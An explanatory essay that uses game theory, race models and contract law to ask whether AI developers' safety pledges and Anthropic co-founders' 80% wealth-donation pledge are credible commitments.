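# Are AI developers' pledges to give away wealth and to behave safely credible commitments?

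## What makes a commitment credible, and which pledges are at issue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. They and some of their competitors have made public promises about how they will develop AI, who will control the company and where the money will go. Fore (2026) reported in January, in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders are pledging to give away that share. Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so the pledge covered roughly $21 billion, but the estimate did not account for funding talks that would nearly double the company's value. Several developers have also promised at some point to hold back a model that proved too dangerous.

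AI founders have pledged to give away their fortunes, and their companies have pledged to withhold dangerous models. Both pledges may be sincere, but they are easy to make while the fortunes exist only on paper and the dangerous models have not been built. They become harder to keep when a founder has to sign the transfer or a company has to cancel a launch.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when keeping it has come to require sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about powerful AI, defines a commitment as credible if the other side believes that the promiser will uphold it. It notes that game theorists also require upholding it to be the rational choice when the time comes. The difference matters here because the public can believe a promise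 that nothing supports or doubt one secured by a good contract.

### Three kinds of promise

A donation pledge, such as the 80% pledge, is a promise by a founder, employee or company to give wealth or shares to charitable or public purposes. Other Anthropic employees have promised shares that could be worth billions, according to Fore, and the company says it will match them. Keeping such a pledge costs the donor money but does not require delaying any models.

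A safety pledge is a developer's voluntary public promise about testing, securing, disclosing, delaying or halting its AI work. Many of these promises are part of a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A business that keeps such a promise loses revenue and may fall behind a rival.

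A control arrangement is a legal structure that decides who elects directors and votes on company matters, separately from who gets the profits. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, within limits. The great advantage of such a structure over a public statement is that it doesn't rely on people remembering their good intentions, though it does depend on who can amend it.

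A founder's generosity doesn't show that the company is cautious. Founders could keep either pledge without keeping the other, for example by giving away every dollar and still releasing a reckless model. A pledge to give might encourage caution, since someone who will keep only a fifth of each extra dollar has less to gain personally from haste. But the same person may want the other four-fifths for charities badly enough to rush anyway.

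### Shares, and when they become money

Equity is ownership of a company through shares. A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can issue some shares with extra votes and others with none, which is one way a shareholder's control can differ from their financial stake. A private company's shares have no stock exchange price, so investors negotiate a price when they buy new ones. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. A founder worth $3.7 billion at that valuation may have little cash.

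Employees' equity usually vests, meaning that they earn the shares in stages, commonly over four years, and forfeit the remainder if they leave early. In an initial public offering (IPO), the company sells shares to the general public for the first time and lists them on an exchange, after which a holder can find a buyer on any trading day. Insiders normally wait longer, because the banks that run the offering ask them to sign a lock-up, a contract not to sell for a set period, often about six months. A donor may therefore pledge shares years before they are easy to sell, but has a much weaker excuse for delaying the donation once the lock-up ends.

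Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. If directors turn down profit for that purpose, they can defend the decision against angry shareholders more easily than directors of an ordinary company could. But they don't have to give the purpose any fixed weight, so a board that heavily favours profit has not clearly breached its duty.

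### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that an act that is best to promise today may not be best to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government would like nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are built, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build on the flood plain, and the army engineers then build the levees.

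The mathematics is short. A government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ for two periods, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and a function S scores the outcome for society. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second, so the best plan, made in advance, chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The long final product is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour (on whether people build, in the example). By the second period, x₁ is already fixed. A government that does what is best at that point therefore drops that product from the sum and, in general, picks a different π₂ from the one it announced. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. A later decision-maker who weighs the whole future correctly can still depart from the plan, because nothing makes him count the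 effect that people's expectations of his choice had on their earlier decisions.

A safety pledge fits this pattern closely. A company gets much of the benefit of promising to halt a dangerous model early, when engineers are choosing an employer and legislators are deciding whether to step in. By the time a model fails its test, the company already has those benefits, but it can only earn revenue from the model by launching it. Even a board of decent, far-sighted people could conclude that it should launch.

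One remedy is to change the promiser's incentives beforehand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Swearing that he will go no higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can check this. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling found the same logic in corporations' legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract, because it could not bind itself to keep its promises.

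Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make his word more credible. Tying hands means arranging a penalty that he suffers only if he breaks the promise. A sunk-cost signal is a cost he bears now, whatever he does later. For example, if someone who vows to exercise buys a non-refundable year's gym membership, the purchase suggests that she was serious when she made it, but it adds no penalty for quitting because the money is gone whether or not she goes. If she instead bets a friend $500 that she will go every week, she loses the money if she quits. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon's article with clearing up confusion between commitment and signalling in the study of international relations.

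Discussions of AI companies risk the same confusion. Shares that a founder has already given to a charity are a sunk cost. The gift reveals something about the founder, but it adds no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Fearon's categories to AI. It classed public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It added costs that the sender incurs in instalments, such as continuing verification of AI systems, and costs incurred up front that later conduct can offset, such as investment in more interpretable models. Classing a public testing promise as tying hands assumes that somebody will notice a breach and penalise the company for it, which is an empirical question.

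*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes credible commitments in commerce as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and finds them mainly where the parties have made specialised investments that they cannot reverse. Its subtitle uses the word "hostages", which refers to a very old practice. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that oaths did not always suffice in the Peloponnesian Wars, and belligerents handed over hostages to back a peace. A tenant's deposit is a household example. The landlord holds a month's rent and keeps it if the tenant wrecks the flat. The deposit gives the tenant a reason to behave and the landlord some compensation if the tenant does not, provided that the landlord would return the money to a good tenant and keep it from a bad one.

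Patell and Guest describe two ways these devices can weaken. The first is power shift, in which a penalty that looked heavy when the promiser was weak looks light once the promiser is strong. They are writing about states, but the same reasoning applies to companies. By Fore's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to a reported $350 billion in talks in January 2026. A $100 million penalty would have equaled about 2.4% of the company's value at the earlier date and 0.03% at the later one. The second is type shift, in which new people take over the decision or the same people come to want different things. Companies are exposed to this too, since they replace directors and chief executives more easily than states replace governments.

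Reiter's more basic objection is that the powerful avoid binding themselves in the first place. He argues that governments kept their freedom to stay out of wars, because being dragged into the wrong one would do too much harm. Cold War theorists, by contrast, described alliances and small garrisons abroad as devices that left a government no choice but to fight. Reiter's evidence concerns war, and a company can sign a binding contract, but AI developers have a similar reason to avoid strict rules. Such a rule might halt the wrong model, or stop a careful developer while a careless one carries on. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related worry, that safer development may be a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. These are respectable reasons for flexibility, but a company with no intention of stopping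 would give the same ones.

### Five tests

Whether a particular pledge deserves belief comes down to five questions, and they are the same for every company:

1. Is the promise specific enough that the promiser could break it?
2. Would anyone outside see a breach?
3. Who can change the promise, and with what notice?
4. What does a breach cost the promiser?
5. Does the promised act bear on safe conduct at all?

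Vague pledges also tend to be hard to check. Schelling's example is the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which declared in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not settled what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the promise was implausible. The usual remedy is to tie the promise to something outsiders can observe, as an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays him on sales. A developer's promise to publish its test results before each release is easier to check than a promise to "take safety seriously", which it can hardly fail to keep. Publishing results is still only a stand-in for being safe.

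Someone who can amend a promise may not need to break it. Schelling points out that in the house example, the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. He also notes that anyone retreating from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the commitment. A company that writes its own safety policy can both release itself from the policy and reinterpret it, unless someone else must consent. Advance notice of changes helps even where consent is not required, because it gives employees, customers and governments some time to object.

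For a promise to be credible, the penalty for breaking it has to exceed what the promiser would gain at the time by breaking it. Otherwise, Patell and Guest observe, an actor with bad intentions can make the same promise as a good one and later break it. Loss of reputation is often the only penalty available, and it requires both publicity and future dealings that the promiser cares about. Splitting a promise into parts makes it easier to rely on. In Schelling's example, two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other does, can pay in small alternating sums, so that neither ever risks more than one small payment. Similarly, a donor who gives a tenth every year lets the public check his word early, while one who promises to give everything by the end of his life offers no such check.

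A promise can do well on all the other questions and still fail the one about safe conduct. For example, an irrevocable gift of shares to a malaria charity is specific and visible, but it doesn't change how the developer tests its models. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests that regulators look for signals tightly associated with robust assurances of good behaviour, and a large donation need not be one.

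A builder's completion bond shows how the tests apply to an ordinary promise. Suppose a builder agrees to finish a school by September. Halfway through, the price of steel rises and a better-paid job appears across town, so abandoning the school becomes more profitable than finishing it. Suing may be useless because the builder may have no assets to pay damages, and Schelling lists such a contractor among those who cannot make a convincing promise. To guard against this, the owner requires a bond from a surety, usually an insurance company, before work starts. If the builder defaults, the surety must either arrange for someone to finish the school or pay the owner, up to the sum in the bond. It can then seek repayment from the builder.

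The contract specifies drawings and a date, so it is clear what would count as a breach, and an unfinished school is hard to hide. The builder can change the terms only with the owner's agreement, and a large enough change may give the surety grounds to dispute its liability. The builder's fee for the bond is a sunk cost, so his incentive to finish comes from the surety's claim on his assets and the likelihood that no surety will back him again. If he goes bankrupt, that claim may be worth little, but the owner still gets a school because the bond does not rely on the builder's incentives alone. Whether the bond secures safe conduct depends on the drawings. If they omit the fire exits, a surety that finishes the school as drawn has still honoured the bond.

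## Formal models of safety pledges and donation pledges

Rival AI developers who promise caution usually have no surety, a third party like the one a school's owner can turn to if the builder abandons the job. A small game shows how credible their promises are without one. Its numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from any company's accounts.

### A game between two developers

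Each of two developers can either finish its tests before releasing a model (working safely) or skip some of them (working fast). The table shows what each earns in a round, with the row developer's payoff first.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Work fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do better if both are safe (3 each) than if both are fast (2 each). But each gets 1 more by going fast whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival is safe, 2 instead of 1 if the rival is fast), so both go fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

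Suppose both developers now publicly pledge to work safely. If breaking the pledge carries no penalty, the payoffs in the table don't change, and working fast remains the better choice. This is true even if each developer believes the other's pledge, because working fast is also the best response to a rival that keeps its pledge.

A penalty changes the numbers. Let a developer that breaks its pledge lose s if somebody catches it, and let p be the probability of that. Going fast now earns 4 − ps against a safe rival and 2 − ps against a fast one, so safety is the better choice in both cases once

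ps > 1

If outsiders always notice a breach, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to deter it. If they notice one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than three times what a developer earns in a good round. A company also can't lose more than it has. The 1 on the right-hand side is the temptation to breach, and if it grows to 5, the required penalty also grows fivefold.

Developers also meet again, which gives them a way to punish each other without any outside help. Suppose each works safely as long as the other has always done so, and goes fast for ever after the first breach. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. A developer that keeps its pledge earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. Keeping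 the pledge is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If an outside event has probability h of ending the race after each round, the discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). A fairly patient developer with δ = 0.9 then stops cooperating once h exceeds 44%.

The threat weakens faster if the breach itself can end the race. Suppose a developer that breaks away has a probability w of getting so far ahead that it goes on collecting 4 in every later round, whatever its rival does. The condition becomes

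δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − w))

At w = 1/4, the discount factor must be at least 2/3 for a developer to keep the pledge. At w = 1/2 it would have to be 1, so no developer keeps the pledge, however patient it is. An executive who thinks that the first company to automate its own research will gain a permanent lead is assuming a high w, so a rival's threat to retaliate will do little to deter him.

The grim trigger is a conditional pledge, and the game shows why such a pledge is easier to keep than a unilateral one. A developer that has pledged to be safe whatever its rival does gets 1 a round against a rival that always goes fast, when it could get 2 by breaking the pledge. Patience doesn't help, because the loss recurs every round. The pledge also rewards the rival for going fast, with 4 a round instead of 3. If the developer has pledged to be safe only while its rival is, it takes that loss for just one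 round, and the rival's payoff then drops from 4 to 2. But the condition also gives the developer a ready excuse to go fast. Unless the pledge states which rivals count and what evidence would show that they have sped up, the developer can decide for itself that the condition has failed.

### When both developers share the danger

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the disaster that safety work is meant to prevent. Suppose that fast work by either developer exposes both to a catastrophe with an expected loss of D to each, and that a second fast developer adds nothing to the risk. Against a safe rival, going fast yields 4 − D, which is worse than the 3 from staying safe if D is greater than 1. Against a fast rival, going fast is still better, at 2 − D rather than 1 − D, because the rival has already created the risk. When D is greater than 1, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, both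 safe or both fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Even an unenforced pledge can be useful here, because neither developer wants to break it so long as it expects the other to keep it.

The game the developers are playing therefore depends on how dangerous they think the work is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, rejects the prisoner's dilemma label on these grounds and lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders. Two chief executives with the same sales forecasts could disagree about D by a factor of a hundred, so a pledge that makes sense to one would look like a mistake to the other.

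A richer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a similar result. The model covers when two profit-seeking firms would slow the development of AI capabilities without a government. The paper dates from September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown. Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant rate g that is slower than full speed. The firms are safe while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the leader gets further ahead. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

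Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the effective hazard, the constant risk at which an all-out race from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it actually is. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and keeping pace with safety ("pacing") is not an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every opportunity is not an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A public pledge can help most in this middle range, where the firms need some reason to expect pacing.

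In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the two cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, inside the band between them. A leader that slows down for a rival willing to do the same ends up on a permanently safe path. If the rival races regardless, a leader that waits for it to catch up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. A modest penalty, or a modest concern for people outside the company, would be enough to make unilateral restraint the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which took social losses into account would find pacing easier to sustain.

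Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a developer may have a much better model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of length L before rivals can see what a firm has built. A firm that cheats gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anybody responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. For much of the middle band, pacing survives only if the lag is below a maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal progress. When the effective hazard is low, however, even full openness does not produce pacing.

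There are only two of these firms, and they know the true hazard, can stop and restart at no cost, and never win the race outright. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms, which divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of them go to speed, and an AGI that does arrive is more likely to bring doom. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such a firm should welcome a device that binds everyone, and in the model commitment devices can improve welfare, but only in some environments.

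People don't always act as these models assume, so it is useful to watch real people play. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online volunteers who raced in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the player who was further ahead when it ended won a prize of 100. The winner could lose everything in a setback, and the probability of this rose with their share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

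The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as reckless as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical support for this depended on which other factors the researchers included. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. Still, a conditional pledge relies on players' tendency to match a rival's last move, and the same tendency means that one breach can set off others.

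### Letting developers choose whether to pledge

These models all assume that everyone is party to the same arrangement. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) instead let developers choose whether to pledge. They use evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require developers to calculate an optimal plan. A hundred developers meet in pairs and follow fixed strategies, but each tends to copy strategies that earn more than its own.

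In the races that Han and colleagues simulate, working safely reduces a developer's payoff by 1 each round, while working unsafely avoids this reduction and is 1.5 times as fast. A developer that always works safely needs about 100 rounds to finish. The two developers divide a benefit of 4 each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability r.

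Because the prize is so large, speed and risk settle nearly everything. Write s for the speed of unsafe work. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times sooner than two safe ones would, but each has only a 1 − r chance of keeping its part. Unsafe work is therefore better for the pair if

s(1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/s

At a speed s of 1.5, that means a risk r below about a third. The imitators keep working unsafely at higher risks than this, because an unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize. Safe work replaces unsafe work only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), about 78%. Between a third and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though the developers would do better if they were all safe.

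Han and colleagues then let each pair agree beforehand to work safely, if both are willing, and follow five strategies:

- One developer never pledges and always works safely.
- Another openly declines to pledge and works unsafely.
- A cheat pledges and then works unsafely.
- A loyal pledger works safely if its partner has also pledged, and unsafely otherwise, but leaves punishment to others.
- A punisher does the same as the loyal pledger and also slows down a partner that cheats, at some cost to its own speed.

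Open refusers dominate when the risk is low. Punishers take over in the lower part of the dilemma range and are joined at higher risks by developers that are safe without any pledge. The researchers also ran the same races without pledges, with punishers targeting every unsafe developer. When punishment slowed its target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppressed risk-taking even where both developers would have gained from it, which is the "over-regulation" of the title. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though weaker sanctions produced less safety in the dilemma range.

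The pledge works by separating developers that commit to restraint from those that don't. A developer that refuses to pledge gains no advantage over pledgers, because they work fast against it. A developer that pledges and then cheats is penalized. As in the two-developer game, whether pledgers show restraint depends on whether their partner does.

Several assumptions behind this result do not hold for real developers. The most serious problem is the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a released AI model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, patients bear much of the harm, but the payoffs do not include them. In the formal model, "collectively" better means better for two AI companies. Letting developers refuse the pledge looks much less attractive when harm to everyone else is counted, because refusers flourish where the risk to themselves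 is low.

The model also makes punishment too easy, since a partner that has kept its word can recognise a cheat and slow it down. A real company can criticise a competitor or poach its researchers, but it can't slow the competitor's training runs. An institution that could do so would need legal powers and inspectors, which would make it close to the regulator that voluntary pledges were supposed to make unnecessary. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts, which would work if rival companies signed contracts that a court could enforce.

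In the model, "safe" has one fixed meaning and the pledge can't change during the race, whereas companies write and revise their own safety frameworks. The frontier also consists of a few unequal companies that face the same rivals year after year, so there is no large population in which reckless strategies can die out. Han and colleagues point out that an earlier version of their model gave the same qualitative results with more than two players. That answers part of this objection, but adding players doesn't make it easier for them to observe one another.

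Another criticism is that the approach is too narrow. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock treats the commitments in Han and colleagues' model as one kind of signal among many, and doubts that they are the most useful kind to study. Outsiders may lack the power to extract commitments from AI companies, and even if they succeed, the work is so complex that they may struggle to judge whether a company is complying. Asking how to make a commitment credible also assumes that companies want the rewards of making a promise without keeping it, which reduces the problem to designing penalties.

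Rosenstock recommends looking at all of a company's visible behaviour, including its ordinary business. The best signals are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle can't make the leap. A harmless frog, by contrast, can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. A statement of ethical principles is more like the frog's colouring. Even if its drafters are sincere, outsiders may learn nothing from it about how the company will act. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether a company is trustworthy in general, meaning that it is competent and treats people's reliance on it as a compelling reason to do what they expect.

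This warning against judging companies only by their promises is fair, and it agrees with the finding that secrecy undermines restraint. But companies can still game a wider set of signals. Rosenstock recalls the story of a colonial government that paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. If the public starts rewarding companies for audits, some will look for lenient auditors. A good record in small matters is also little guide to what a company will do the first time caution would cost it billions, which is when a binding commitment is most useful.

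### What giving away 80% does to a founder's incentives

Han and colleagues mention a different kind of promise, the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI developers would agree in advance to share a large part of any enormous profits with society. It would change how much the winner keeps but not the rules of the race. A donation pledge does the same for one person. If a founder keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar, how much that weakens his motive to rush depends on what he wants the money for.

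The following calculations are illustrative. A hypothetical founder owns shares worth $3.7 billion and has pledged to give away 80% of them, so he expects to keep $740 million. Releasing a model early, without the full tests, would raise the value of his shares by 10%, or $370 million.

If he places no value on the money he gives away, and values every dollar he keeps equally, the pledge cuts his incentive to release early from $370 million to $74 million. Suppose he would also lose some friendships and a lot of sleep by releasing early, and would pay $100 million to avoid this. He would then release the model early if he hadn't made the pledge, but wait if he had. This example is the strongest case for the idea that generosity makes founders more careful.

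The pledge's effect on his decision depends on the harm he risks being something other than a fall in the value of the same shares. Suppose instead that the early release has a 90% chance of raising the shares' value by 10% and a 10% chance of halving it. On average he gains 4%, which is $148 million without the pledge and about $30 million with it. He releases the model in both cases, because the pledge reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same proportion.

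The same thing happens in the race that Han and colleagues describe. If every developer gave away 80% of the prize, cutting it from 10,000 to 2,000, the dilemma range under their payoff formulas would shift only from risks of about 34–78% to about 35–77%. Careful and reckless winners would both give up four-fifths of the prize, so the advantage of recklessness would barely change.

Most people also value an extra dollar less the richer they are. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which satisfaction depends on the logarithm of wealth W. Then

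ln(0.2W) = ln W + ln 0.2

The pledge only subtracts a constant from the founder's satisfaction. A 10% rise in the share price adds ln 1.1, or about 0.095, with or without the pledge. The founder keeps a fifth of each extra dollar, but each dollar he keeps is worth five times as much to him because he has a fifth of the wealth he would have had. In the example with the friendships, his decision would now be the same with or without the pledge. If his satisfaction levelled off faster still, say as −1/W, the pledge would make a given percentage gain five times more valuable to him. If a person with $740 million has nothing left to buy, the founder had little financial reason to hurry even before he pledged anything.

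Nor do donors necessarily think of donated money as lost. Go back to a founder who values every kept dollar equally, and let v be the value to him of giving one dollar away, measured in kept dollars. An extra dollar of wealth is then worth

0.2 + 0.8v

If the founder doesn't care about the charities at all, v is 0 and his incentive to raise the share price is 0.2, a fivefold cut. If he values a dollar for malaria nets as much as a dollar for himself, v is 1 and the pledge doesn't reduce his incentive. If he values it twice as much, v is 2 and his incentive is 1.8, so he has more reason to raise the share price than a selfish founder who has pledged nothing.

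The founder may also not pay. If he follows through with probability q, the share he expects to keep is 1 − 0.8q, which is 20% at q = 1 and 60% at q = 1/2. A founder who privately doubts that he will ever donate therefore has most of his original incentive left, even if he has pledged publicly. If he values a donated dollar at v times a kept one, an extra dollar is worth (1 − 0.8q) + 0.8qv to him. The table gives some values.

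| Probability of paying | Donated dollar worth nothing to him (v = 0) | Worth half a kept dollar (v = 0.5) | Worth a kept dollar (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| q = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pledge strongly restrains a founder only in the top left corner, where he doesn't care about the charities but is certain to pay them. Few people who volunteer to pledge are like this. Donors with a low v are the most likely to back out, while those with a high v will pay gladly but are no less eager for the company to grow. Making the pledge legally binding would raise q to 1, which matters a great deal to the charities, but it wouldn't change v or require anyone to finish a test.

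The founders mostly explain the pledge in other terms. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the pledge alongside Dario Amodei's warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Giving money away addresses that worry directly. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came closer to discussing conduct in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in June. She said philanthropy is built into how the co-founders believe the company should be run, and she spoke of choices that might feel in conflict with "the pure commercial interests of the business". On this account, the pledge and the company's caution come from the same values. If so, the pledge is a sign of the founders' character but does not restrain them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* calls it "a serious acknowledgement of AI's societal risks, not a publicity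 stunt". This is also a judgement about sincerity, and a founder can be sincere at v = 1.

On the other side, *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donations might create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's employees share a workplace, a social circle, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success. If many of them give to similar causes, their preferences could shape which groups get funded, without anyone coordinating this. If those groups scrutinise AI companies, their income would rise and fall with the share price of a company they scrutinise. The post considers the objection that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with each other, some of whom may even support campaigners for a pause in AI development. Its argument requires only that enough of them converge, and it predicts that they will. The founders' pledge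 raises the same concern in a more concentrated form, since it involves seven donors and much larger sums.

Money is only one of the things a founder can gain by hurrying. He may also want access to presidents, or to be the person who built the most important machine in history. He may believe that his rivals are more reckless than he is, and that everyone will be safer if he gets there first. Suppose that in the two-developer game, half of the temptation to go fast comes from money and half from these other motives. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a founder who gives away 80% of the money still feels 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6 of the original temptation. If he gave away all of it, he would still feel half.

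Giving away shares needn't reduce a founder's power either. Anthropic's seven founders will together direct 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These votes don't depend on the size of the founders' financial stakes, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

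## What the donation pledges legally bind

Anthropic says it will dedicate roughly a fifth of its shares to public-benefit purposes, according to The New Indian Express. That total combines the co-founders' 80% pledge, employees' donations, the company's matching gifts and a new company-owned fund. Charities already own some of the shares, but most of the total still depends on what the founders, the employees and the company choose to do.

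### When American courts enforce a promise to give

Suppose a shareholder tells a reporter she will give most of her shares to charities that fight malaria. She has only stated an intention, so no charity can hold her to it. If she signs a form promising 1,000 shares to a named charity by June, the charity may be able to sue her for them. Once she transfers the shares, the charity owns them, and she can't take them back even if she later needs the money.

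It is harder to tell whether the signed form is binding. American courts generally enforce promises made in exchange for something, which lawyers call consideration. A donor usually asks for nothing in return, so a bare promise to make a gift is not a contract. Judges have sometimes found consideration in small details. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death, but paid $1,000 early and later withdrew the rest of the promise. In 1927 New York's highest court made her estate pay, reasoning that when the college accepted the $1,000 it took on a duty to maintain a memorial fund in her name.

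A charity can also argue that it relied on the promise. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow but don't have to, lets a court enforce a promise if the promiser should have expected somebody to act on it, somebody did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A charity that hires a builder because a donor has signed a pledge for a new clinic fits this rule well.

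Section 90 also has a more generous rule for charities, which can enforce a pledge without proving that they relied on it. Iowa's supreme court adopted that rule in 1974 and held a telephone company to its pledge to a college. The highest court in Massachusetts was stricter in 1989. A dying man had promised a synagogue $25,000 in front of witnesses, and the synagogue had put the money in its budget, but the court refused to enforce the promise.

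Even the generous rule requires a promise that a particular charity can enforce. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for a boom in donations, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so this year it secured investments to build a supply chain for many more phones. GiveDirectly is relying on rich donors in the everyday sense, but it is preparing for a general rise in giving, so it has nobody to sue if the money doesn't come. State attorneys general, who oversee charitable assets, can't enforce the pledges either, because a founder's shares don't become charitable assets when he says he will give them away.

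### The co-founders' 80%

Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in an essay in January 2026. The best guide to its present size is Anthropic's prospectus for IPO investors, which the company made public on 26 October and later amended. Financial Express lists the holdings from the amended version, which are 241 million to 245 million shares per founder and about 1.7 billion in total. At the IPO price of $83, those shares were worth about $141 billion, and the pledged 80% comes to $113 billion. KSL puts the pledge at $112 billion. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the listed holdings include some stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that he may only have the right to vote.

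In January the same pledge covered about $21 billion. The fifth that each founder may keep has also grown, to about $4 billion. Forbes estimated each founder's whole fortune at $3.7 billion in January, so a founder could give away the full 80% at the IPO price and still have more than that.

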